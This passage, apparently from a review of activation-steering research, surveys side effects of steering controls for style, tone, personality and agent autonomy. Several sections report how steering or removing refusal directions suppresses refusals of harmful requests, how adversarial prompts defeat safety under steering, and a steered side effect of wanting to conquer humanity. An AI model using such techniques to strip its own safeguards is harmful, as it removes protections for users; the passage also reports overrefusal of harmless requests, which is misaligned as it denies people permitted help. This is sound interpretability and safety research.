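Chang and colleagues used this measure to test how well language models rewrite texts when steered by a written prompt. They scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They paired each of 64 source texts with 32 goals, making 2,048 requests. Each goal was to change three of the four properties by 0.1 to 0.7, and the prompt used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. To avoid penalising a model because these words are vague, they sorted requested and actual changes into matching bins before computing the scores.

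The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1-mini and o3-mini; Llama 3 to 3.3, with 8 or 70 billion parameters; three Qwen3 models; and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. All date from 2025 or earlier, so current commercial models may score differently.

Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect share of 0.718, the lowest in the Llama family. This corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested change and the actual one, so the text moved about as far sideways as it did along the requested change. The model's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen outputs. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in the 70B version, but the side-effect share hardly improved with size. Because most requests covered three properties, some of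 the side-effect share must come from changing those properties in the wrong proportions.

Reading difficulty and formality provide the clearest evidence of entanglement. When a user prompted Llama 3.3 70B to change difficulty without mentioning formality, harder texts also became more formal. The two scores don't have to move together, since the difficulty score depends on word and sentence length and the formality score depends on parts of speech. The median steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted both to move in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions.

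More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but did little to reduce side effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding specific instructions and leaving out a warning against other changes lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The side-effect share stayed high under every prompting strategy.

Generating several texts and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better. With four attempts, the small Llama model reached a median side-effect share of 0.673, lower than any model achieved with one attempt. The small model could therefore write texts with fewer side effects but rarely did so on the first try. Each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.031, so further gains required many more attempts. The method also requires an automatic score for every property the user cares about.

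Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality while keeping the other fixed, so wrong proportions could not affect these scores. The averages on new texts were:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
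|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for few side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for low total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the total error reduced that error by 60% but barely changed the side-effect share. The starting share of 0.147 was low mainly because the untrained model made few changes. It copied 13.2% of the texts word for word, and its miscalibration of 0.986 means that, on average, the error along the requested change was almost as large as the request. The trained model stopped copying and made much larger edits with about the same share of side effects, which is progress. Training on either of the two rewards that covered only part of the error made the other part worse.

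Before training, the average side-effect share was 0.216 for requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.330 for requests to move them in opposite directions. After training, the shares were 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign of more independent control, but it shrank mostly because side effects increased for same-direction requests.

### Side effects on safety behaviours

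In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects of activation steering on a wider set of behaviours. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse less, make up fewer facts or show less demographic bias. They then measured all the other behaviours in the benchmark, whose 18 datasets also cover reasoning, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as flattering the user.

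The researchers compared five methods. DIM and ACE find a direction by difference of means and remove it from the activations. CAA is Panickssery and colleagues' method, based on two-option questions. PCA and LAT add a principal component, and LAT does so at several layers. For each method, they chose the layer and coefficient with the strongest effect on the target, but rejected any setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions.

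Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\text{average of } (y_{\text{steered}} - y)^2}$$

where $y$ is the unsteered model's score on a dataset outside the target. If three such scores change by +0.10, −0.10 and 0, their average change is zero, but the entanglement is 0.08. This is a good choice for judging sliders, since an unexpected improvement is still a side effect. It also means that a high value does not necessarily indicate harm.

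Side effects varied widely between behaviours. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, whatever the target behaviour. Social behaviours and judgements about morals and politics changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other models. The largest single degradation was 76%, in social behaviours. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that their control for warmth also raised sycophancy. Steering against refusal lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%, and steering against made-up facts shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

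Methods with the same target could also have different side effects. Siu and colleagues distinguish made-up facts that contradict a supplied text from those with no source. When they steered Llama against the unsourced kind, PCA also reduced contradictions of the text, while CAA increased them. A designer therefore can't assume that one method will have the same side effects as another, or that a direction without side effects in one model will have none in a second.

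Siu and colleagues suggest that models store more properties than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions for any further properties must overlap with some of these. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiments measured only behaviour.

Limiting when and how strongly a control acts reduced its side effects. Without the check on next-word probabilities, steering against refusal and made-up facts had a stronger effect, but side effects often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which acts only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target cases, kept most of the stronger effect with fewer side effects. It worked less well for bias because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones. It would also help little with a formality slider, which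 has to work on every prompt.

The benchmark tested each method at one setting per target, selected for its effect on that target, so a slider at a lower setting might have smaller side effects. Responses were limited to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for changes in length or structure. The figure of 76% comes from small datasets, with about 110 prompts for each social behaviour. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few per cent on these datasets could be.

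### Three kinds of specificity

Tests of general ability can miss side effects on behaviours close to the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé therefore divide specificity (changing only the intended property) into three kinds. General specificity means the text stays fluent and the model still performs well on unrelated tasks. Control specificity means behaviours related to the target stay the same. Robust specificity means those related behaviours also stay the same when the inputs are unusual. For a formality slider, a test of general specificity could check arithmetic, a test of control specificity could check politeness, and a test of robust specificity could check politeness when the user writes in slang or mixes two languages.

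Goyal and Daumé studied overrefusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it looks dangerous. Their example is a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted steering to make the model answer such requests but still refuse harmful ones. They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and chose each steering strength by its results on ordinary harmless and harmful requests.

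Four of the five methods reliably made the models answer more harmless requests. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, a difference of means raised the share answered from 68% to 100%. The models mostly kept their general abilities. The clear exception was a supervised steering vector in Qwen 2.5 7B, which lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 62% to 33%. The models also mostly continued to refuse ordinary harmful requests, though refusal rates fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in a few cases.

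Robust specificity was much worse. When adversarial prompts disguised the harmful requests, every steering method weakened safety in all four models. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason, which is that the disguise made the activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones. A direction that encouraged answers to harmless requests would then also encourage answers to disguised harmful ones. They saw this on a plot of only two principal components, which can't show the whole difference between the groups. Still, the loss of safety shows that a control can pass tests of general and related behaviour on ordinary prompts and have serious side effects on adversarial ones.

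### Removing one direction from another

One of the five methods, partial orthogonalization, tries to protect the related behaviour by projection. Projection removes from one direction the part that it shares with another. If $v$ is the steering direction and $\hat{u}$ is a direction of length 1 for the property to be preserved, the new direction is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

Suppose that $v$ = (2, 1) is a direction for formality and $\hat{u}$ = (0.6, 0.8) is one for length. Their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the formula subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from $v$ and leaves (0.8, −0.6). This is perpendicular to the length direction, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Its magnitude is less than half that of $v$ because the two directions overlapped heavily. A designer can scale it back up to the original magnitude, but it may still have less effect on formality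 because it has lost the part that $v$ shared with the length direction.

For overrefusal, the method computes one difference of means between harmless requests that look dangerous and ordinary harmless ones. It computes another between harmful and ordinary harmless requests, and projects the first to be perpendicular to the second. It then removes the resulting direction from the model's activations. For the other four methods, Goyal and Daumé used a simpler form of protection. They added refusals of harmful requests to the positive examples, so that the computed direction would not point away from them, although the results were similar without these examples. The table compares projection with a difference of means protected in this way, with changes given in percentage points:

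| Model | Harmless requests answered: difference of means | Harmless requests answered: projection | Safety on harmful requests: difference of means | Safety on harmful requests: projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8 | +9 | −4 | −3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +10 | +7 | −2 | +5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32 | +28 | −8 | +1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +18 | +9 | +4 | +4 |

Projection preserved safety better in three models and equally well in the fourth, but its effect on the target was weaker in three. This trade-off is expected when two directions overlap. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection, because one method adds a direction to the activations and the other removes one. Under adversarial prompts, projection did somewhat less damage to safety than the difference of means, but still weakened it in every model.

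Hahm and colleagues tested projection more directly, by steering the same model with and without it. At each layer, they removed the direction for the second behaviour from the direction for the first. The new direction still raised the target behaviour to 100%, but the side effect remained. Its highest rate went from 60% to 70% for the preference for acacias, from 90% to 80% for the wish to conquer humanity, and from 70% to 60% for the discouragement of friendships. The most effective layers and coefficients changed, so projection may help at a particular setting. The sensitivity formula would predict that the side effect remains if the later layers produce the second behaviour in response to the first.

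Another experiment did break the link, by first training the model not to show the second behaviour. Later training on the first behaviour then no longer produced the second at all. This approach requires knowing the side effect beforehand and changing the weights. It suits a behaviour that nobody wants, such as urging people to give up their friends, but it wouldn't work for length, which a formality slider should leave unchanged.

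## How many controls are needed and how they combine

Each added slider creates more work for a designer who corrects side effects one by one. Five sliders form ten pairs, and either slider in a pair can disturb the other, which is a good reason to keep a panel small. Researchers call a small set of controls "low-dimensional", but the term can refer either to the number of directions in activation space that the software has to push along to change a single behaviour or to the number of settings a person has to choose.

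The number of controls can differ from the number of directions they push along and the number of kinds of change they produce in the text. A formality slider could push along three directions in a fixed ratio, and the writer would set only one number. A panel could have five sliders with five separate directions and produce only one kind of change.

### What a small panel can reach

Fewer controls mean fewer possible results. Suppose users care about four properties of a text, each with five levels. Four independent sliders can produce all 625 combinations. If the designer puts formality and reading difficulty on one slider, so that they always rise together, only 125 combinations remain, and a public office can no longer get letters that are formal but easy to read.

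Whether the loss matters depends on what people ask for. Mallavarapu and Gu offered two axes per prompt, which could have covered at most 52% of the changes people wanted. More sliders would cover more requests but take more testing. The four sliders in the example need only 20 measurements, five for each, if they don't affect each other, but the designer may need to measure all 625 combinations if they do. A designer can therefore offer more controls when they are well separated.

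### Refusal and its directions

Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control over it. They add directions one after another and look for the point where the score levels off. In an invented example, success rates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 81% with one, two, three and five directions would mean a dimensionality of three. Rates of 90%, 91%, 90% and 91% would mean a dimensionality of one.

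The software brings out the behaviour by adding the directions to the activations, and suppresses it by removing the part of each activation that lies along them. The pattern has to appear in both cases. For example, if an activation is (3, 4, 2), removing the part along the first axis leaves (0, 4, 2), and removing the parts along the first two axes leaves (0, 0, 2).

One study compared refusals that come from safety training with refusals in general, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion because an instruction says to refuse everything. For safety refusals, it used the differences in activations between 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. For general refusals, it used the differences between a refusal and a helpful reply in 200 pairs of replies to harmless questions. The study extracted directions from these differences in several ways, including principal components and clustering,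 which sorts the differences into groups and averages each group. With a single group, clustering gives the ordinary difference of means.

One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding it induced refusals of harmless requests almost as well as adding several directions did, and removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, so more than one direction can be enough on its own to control a behaviour.

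General refusals resisted control even with five directions. In Llama, adding directions stopped helping after about three, and removing them did not stop the refusals. In Qwen, removing directions changed the refusals but made the text incoherent. The directions for safety refusals had little effect on general ones, so a slider labelled "refusal" could work on one kind and fail on the other.

Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry. That may be right, but the two sets of directions also come from different material, the safety directions from requests and the general ones from completed replies. The end of a refusing reply may reflect the wording of a refusal rather than its cause. The general tests also ask the model to disobey an explicit instruction. If the ability to follow instructions produces these refusals, removing it could easily damage the rest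 of the text, as happened in Qwen. The result shows that these five directions were not enough, but not how many would be.

### Values on a circle

A straight slider fits a property whose values lie along a line, but some properties have another shape. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that take at least two numbers to describe. Latitude and longitude don't count as one such feature if they vary independently, because two separate one-dimensional features describe them just as well. Dog breeds don't count either if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either of these ways.

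The clearest examples were the days of the week and the months, which lie in order around circles. To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They moved the point for the named day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

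If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Wednesday is (0.39, 0.49), which is in the same direction as Tuesday but only 62% as far from the centre. A dial that sets the angle would instead move the activation along the circle, through Tuesday. The user would still set one number, while the software moved the activation in two dimensions.

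Such a dial may still not change the output smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The change was smoother at layer 28, close to the output. They argue that this explains the smooth weekday steering in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

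They also tested whether the positions between days represent times of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event, such as a train's departure, by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. A designer who wanted to control both day and hour would need a second control, because the first would in effect only select one of the seven days.

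The weekday results are weak evidence about style because weekdays are separate values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour to later work. Formality may not need a curve, since Engels and colleagues found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, though they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

### Five directions with one main effect

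Jia Qing Yap reports the opposite mismatch in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Yap aimed to build five separate controls for an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as web search. Yap wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for more of a trait and the other for less. Yap then trained a linear classifier on the features of a sparse autoencoder to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

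Yap computes the steering direction by multiplying each feature's decoder vector by the classifier's weight for that feature and adding the results. With weights of 2 and −1 and decoder vectors of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the direction is 2 × (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, −0.8). Changing features inside the autoencoder would be less flexible, because the autoencoder keeps only the strongest few features for each token, so changes to the others have no effect.

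Yap tested the directions on 50 tasks in which the model could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. The traits responded to stronger steering in three ways:

- Autonomy and deference followed an inverted U. For autonomy, the average number of tool calls other than questions rose from 0.30 without steering to 2.10 at a coefficient of 2, then fell to 1.92 at 3 and to zero at 5.
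- Tool use changed abruptly. The share of tasks with no tool calls rose from 38% to 58% at a coefficient of 2 and then dropped to 26% at 3, where 88% of the calls were web searches.
- Persistence and risk calibration only suppressed behaviour. The model asked fewer questions but did little else instead.

The second shape depends on the measure. The average number of tool calls other than questions rose at every step, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00, so that measure shows no reversal.

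The next table gives the effect of each direction, at a coefficient of 2, on all five traits. Effects are measured in Cohen's d, the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by the spread of the individual results.

| Direction turned up | Autonomy | Deference | Tool use | Risk | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | −0.94 | +1.00 | +0.94 | +0.37 |
| Tool use | +0.68 | −0.68 | +0.62 | +0.45 | +0.08 |
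| Persistence | +1.29 | −1.29 | +0.25 | +0.47 | −0.52 |
| Risk calibration | +1.29 | −1.29 | +0.26 | +0.40 | −0.49 |
| Deference | +0.52 | −0.52 | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.19 |

All five directions raised autonomy and lowered deference, even the one meant to raise deference. No direction had its largest effect on its own trait. The directions for persistence and risk calibration had almost identical effects, so a control panel would need only one of those two sliders. Yap concludes that all five directions mainly act on a single axis, which runs from asking the user to acting alone.

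The measures make this conclusion look stronger than it is. A run counted as autonomous if the model asked the user nothing and as deferent if it asked anything, so the deference column is the autonomy column with the sign reversed. A model that did nothing would also count as autonomous. This probably explains why persistence and risk calibration, which mostly suppressed activity, had the largest effects on autonomy. Yap acknowledges the overlap and relies on the separate counts for tool use and risk, but only three of the five directions had a clear effect on tool use.

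The directions also led to different kinds of action. When the model was steered for autonomy, 48% of its tool calls ran code. When it was steered along the tool-use direction at a coefficient of 3, almost all of them were web searches. One slider for how much the model acts on its own would replace much of the panel, but a user might still want a separate control for choosing between searching and coding.

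### When two directions overlap

Even sliders that do different jobs can interfere when a user raises both. Take two directions of length 1, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With both coefficients at 1, the software adds

$$(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)$$

Suppose two sliders are both set to 1, and their directions have unit length and a cosine of 0.6 between them. Each slider adds 0.6 to the push along the other's direction, so the push along each direction is 1.6 instead of 1. To get a push of exactly 1 along both, the software would have to lower both coefficients to 0.625.

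Directions in real models can reinforce or oppose each other. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between directions for conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine was 0.46 for casual and empathetic and −0.45 for concise and expert. If a user turned up both directions in a pair by 1, the push along each would be 1.46 for the first pair and 0.55 for the second. Directions can also differ in length. Among the personality traits in the same study, the longest direction at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate a plain sum.

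Rescaling the directions to equal length removes the second problem but not the first. For any number of independent directions, the software can solve equations for the coefficients that give the intended pushes. But Ghasemi and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how strongly to push each property. A designer has to find out by testing, and changing one coefficient can change the right value for the others.

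ORBIT, the method Ghasemi and colleagues propose, makes one rotation instead of adding several directions. It splits each activation into the part that lies in the space of the chosen directions and the part outside it, then rotates the first part to point at a combined target and leaves the second alone. The target gives most weight to the directions that the activation currently points away from, and ORBIT does not change an activation that already points toward all of them. Ghasemi and colleagues report stronger and more balanced results than with summed directions. The method is less suited to a slider because the rotation always goes all the way to the target. A user could switch "concise" on or off, but could adjust only the strength of an optional extra push.

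Simply adding directions together can also work. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) added each direction at the layer where it worked best on its own. On four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they combined a change of output language with other changes, such as shorter answers. They scored the combinations with a harmonic mean, which a single poor result pulls down sharply. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18 but an ordinary average of 0.5.

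Two directions worked together under this strict test, but three did so only partly. The directions were nearly perpendicular, and combinations were less reliable when the directions overlapped more. Kang and colleagues studied a fairly easy case because a text's language has little to do with its length, whereas concise and expert writing conflict more directly.

Controls at different layers still interact, because a change at one layer alters the activations that reach the next. Some controls learn how strongly to act on each activation, and one trained alone is never exposed to activations that another control has changed. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) therefore proposes training all such controls in a combination together.

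### One push computed for several properties

K-Steering replaces the sum of fixed directions with a push that the software computes for each activation. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train one small neural network to recognise several properties in a model's activations. The network gives every property a score. To steer, the software combines the scores into a loss $L$, the average score of the unwanted properties minus the average score of the wanted ones, and moves the activation $a$ in the direction that lowers $L$ fastest:

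$$a' = a - \alpha \nabla L$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which $L$ changes as each number in the activation increases. The network's scores can be nonlinear, so the change K-Steering makes can depend on the current activation. If the scores were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and K-Steering would add a fixed direction too.

Suppose a user wants a response to be both expert and concise. The "expert" score rises with an activation's first number until that number reaches 3 and then stays flat, while the "concise" score rises with the second number. At (1, 0), the software pushes equally on both numbers. At (4, 0), increasing the first number would no longer raise the "expert" score, so the software pushes only on the second, whereas a fixed sum of directions would keep pushing on both.

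Oozeer and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions, ToneBank for conversational tones and DebateMix for styles of argument, such as analogy or moral framing. As the main rival, they averaged the difference-of-means directions for the chosen properties. An average points the same way as a sum, and they searched for the best strength for every combination, so the comparison also applies to summed directions. A separate classifier measured how much more probable the wanted properties became in the model's last layer:

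| Properties and method | ToneBank, OLMo | ToneBank, Llama | ToneBank, Mistral | DebateMix, OLMo | DebateMix, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed direction | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| One, K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Two, averaged directions | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Two, K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three, averaged directions | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
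| Three, K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering had the larger effect in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception, two tones in Mistral, contradicts the paper's statement that K-Steering did better in every comparison. Its advantage was largest for single properties, where there is nothing to combine. With three properties, neither method raised the probabilities by more than 0.09.

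The classifier may also favour K-Steering because it has the same design as the network that computes the push. It could respond to changes in the activations that a reader would not notice in the text. Oozeer and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the text for the combinations where the two methods differed most. The judge preferred K-Steering in eight of ten cases with one or two properties, but in only two of five cases with three. When the researchers steered at every layer instead of one, each method scored higher on two of six pairs of debate styles, and the methods tied on the other two. K-Steering preserved general knowledge better. On a short test, its accuracy matched the unsteered model's in every condition, while averaged directions lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

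The evidence for a joint push is therefore mixed, and a joint push takes several orders of magnitude more computing per text than adding a direction. In these experiments, K-Steering takes a list of wanted and unwanted properties and one strength for all of them, so a control panel would have a row of tick boxes and a single slider. A user could ask for "expert and concise" but not for "very concise and slightly expert". Designers could give each property its own weight in the loss, but Oozeer and colleagues didn't test that. To add a tone that the network hasn't learned, designers need new labelled examples and have to retrain the network, whereas a panel of separate directions needs only one more direction.

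## Whether the label says what the control does

A writer using a control panel sees a word beside each slider, not the direction it controls, so a designer has to choose that word. Researchers often call a control with a sensible label "interpretable", by which they can mean any of three things.

- The name is accurate. Turning up "formality" makes the text more formal, not just longer or more old-fashioned.
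- The settings are predictable. A person who sees the slider at 0.5 has a fair idea of what the text will be like.
- The direction matches something the model uses. When the model writes formally without steering, activity along this direction is part of how it does so.

A control can have an accurate name and predictable settings even if the model does not use the control's direction. Suppose a designer computes a formality direction from examples in which nearly all the formal texts are business letters. The direction might work by making the model treat every request as a request for a business letter. Emails and reports would become more formal in even steps, and users would have no reason to complain about the label. But a formal wedding speech might open with "Dear Sir or Madam" because the model would be treating it as a letter.

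### Naming an axis automatically

If a designer computes a direction from formal and informal examples, the label comes from the choice of examples. A principal component has no such label, so someone has to look at texts and work out what it changes. In DimSteer, Mallavarapu and Gu automate this with a language model as judge:

1. The software samples 30 responses to the user's prompt and gives each a score, which is the position of its average activation along the axis.
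2. It sorts the responses by score and takes examples from both ends.
3. It shows both sets to the judge, Llama 3 8B, which returns a label of one or two words, a yes or no on whether the positive end has more of the named property, a score for coherence and a one-sentence reason.
4. If the answer is no, the software reverses the direction and swaps the examples.

The last step matters because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If the casual texts were at the positive end and the judge chose the name "Formality", the slider would work backwards without the reversal.

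DimSteer also removes duplicate sliders, but it identifies them by the spelling of their labels. If two labels share four letters in a row, it keeps only the axis that explains more variation. It therefore keeps both "Vivid" and "Sensational", although they sound like much the same control, and would treat "Directness" and "Politeness" as duplicates because both contain "ness". A better filter would compare the texts that the sliders produce.

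A label based on unsteered samples may also fail to describe what the slider does. The slider adds a direction to the activations, which may not reproduce the difference the judge named between those samples. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu address this by showing the judge two steered texts, one at −0.6 along the axis and the other at 0.6. The judge must answer in one word and may not name the subject matter.

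### What people made of the labels

The main test of these labels is the study of Qwen3.5-4B described earlier, in which eight annotators made 245 different requests for sliders. The top two axes matched a request 72.8% of the time (precision) and covered 43.6% of what each person had asked for (recall). Both figures measure how closely the judge's labels resemble the words people choose, so they would be just as high if the sliders had no effect.

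The match counts also depend on how similar two words must be. In one run, Mallavarapu and Gu found that 25 of the 40 labels matched at the study's threshold, 32 at a looser one, and 10 when the words had to be identical. Some looseness is reasonable, because "sarcasm" and "snarkiness" ought to match, and the annotators' own requests agreed with one another only 47.2% of the time. The labels were fairly stable over nine repetitions with fresh samples. Counting synonyms as the same label, 82.5% of the axes had a label that reappeared for the same prompt.

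To test the labels' accuracy, a second part of the study had the same eight people read the texts from the two poles of each axis and rate how well the label fitted, from 1 to 5. Of the 320 ratings, 75.6% were 4 or 5. Ratings from different people matched exactly 57.5% of the time and were within one point of each other 90.9% of the time. The second figure is less informative because any mixture of 4s and 5s would meet that standard.

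The raters knew the label when they judged the texts, which makes the test easy to pass. For a message celebrating a project launch, the axis "Formality" ran from a text beginning "Hey Team!" to one beginning "Greetings esteemed colleagues". The second text is more formal, but it is also very boastful, and a rater might have accepted "Pomposity" just as readily. A stricter test would hide the label and ask raters to choose it from several plausible ones.

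The ratings also cover only the two ends of each axis, so they give no evidence about the settings in between. Mallavarapu and Gu say that they did not test whether the named property changes monotonically with the coefficient. The people who later moved DimSteer's sliders themselves rated the accuracy of the labels at a median of 5 out of 7.

### Features named after what activates them

Labels for sparse autoencoder features usually come from a language model, which is given the passages where a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. The label therefore describes when the feature is active, which depends on its encoder vector. Steering adds the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations, and the effect on the text can be quite different from what the label describes.

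*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from a Gemma 2 model, using features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One feature in an early layer responds strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up a lot made the model continue "She saw a" with "school" over and over. This makes sense if the feature normally records that the model has just read "primary", because "school" is a likely next word. Similarly, a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses". A slider labelled "primary" or "contact" would produce the word that tends to follow its label.

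Another feature, in a late layer, had an effect a user would want. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about hair, as in "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". None of the words that activated it most strongly were words for hair, so a label based on its inputs would probably have missed this effect.

To find features like this one, Arad and colleagues first multiply a feature's decoder list by the matrix that the model uses to score its vocabulary, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and look for the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the score is

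$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p \;-\; \text{the same quantity without steering}$$

The subtracted quantity is close to zero for a neutral prompt, so one run per feature is enough. The "hair" feature scored 0.808 and the "primary" feature 0.000005.

They scored 100 features in every layer of two Gemma models. High input scores were common in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third, and few features had both. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no real difference. The test is partly circular because it uses the same 20 tokens to select features and to measure their effect.

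AxBench provides a more independent check, because a language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Features from layer 20 with an output score of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 out of 2, compared with the 0.191 that AxBench had reported for sparse autoencoder features. From such comparisons, Arad and colleagues describe their gains as two- to threefold. But when they repeated AxBench's test without any filter, the average was 0.293, so the filter itself raised the score by a factor of 1.9. At layer 31, it raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470, a factor of only 1.2.

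The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed. A high score for hair doesn't help a designer who needs a formality slider. The output score may also undervalue a formality feature, which could work by slightly changing the probabilities of hundreds of words without making any of them very probable. The score still seems well worth using to reject features such as "primary" with little compute.

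Some designers choose the few features whose activity correlates most strongly with the target behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that these were not consistently the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a trained classifier tended to steer about equally well, so a designer who takes only the highest-scoring features may overlook good ones.

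### Personality traits as sliders

Personality is a demanding test for labels because a word such as "extraversion" stands for a whole pattern of behaviour. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that control the Big Five traits, which psychologists commonly use to describe personality. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further.

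For each trait, Zhang and colleagues used 500 pairs of sentences that describe opposite reactions to the same situation. At a karaoke night, for example, the extravert picks upbeat songs and urges others to join in, while the introvert mostly watches. They chose as candidates the features that were active much more often for one reaction than for the other. They then steered with each candidate and checked whether the model's answers changed in line with the trait.

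Many candidates did not have the effect their labels described. One seemed well labelled as conscientiousness because it was active in 88.4% of the conscientious sentences and only 9.6% of the others. But when it was used for steering, the model responded that it would remain "calm and focused" in a complex situation at every setting from −5 to 5.

Three psychologists reviewed 723 candidate features and accepted 138. A large Qwen model judged the same candidates and accepted 286, including 103 of the psychologists' 138. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model found 75% of the valid features, and they recommend it as an aid under human supervision. However, the psychologists had rejected 183 (64%) of the features it accepted. On a control panel, each of these would be a slider that didn't do what its label said. DimSteer shows users labels that a much smaller judge wrote and no human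 checked, though its judge has the easier task of naming a difference between two sets of texts.

Zhang and colleagues then chose one feature per trait and gave the steered model a personality questionnaire. Each score below is the share of valid answers that were typical of someone high in the trait. The last two columns come from a prompting method that described the desired personality.

| Trait | Unsteered | Feature at −5 | Feature at +5 | Prompt for low | Prompt for high |
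|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

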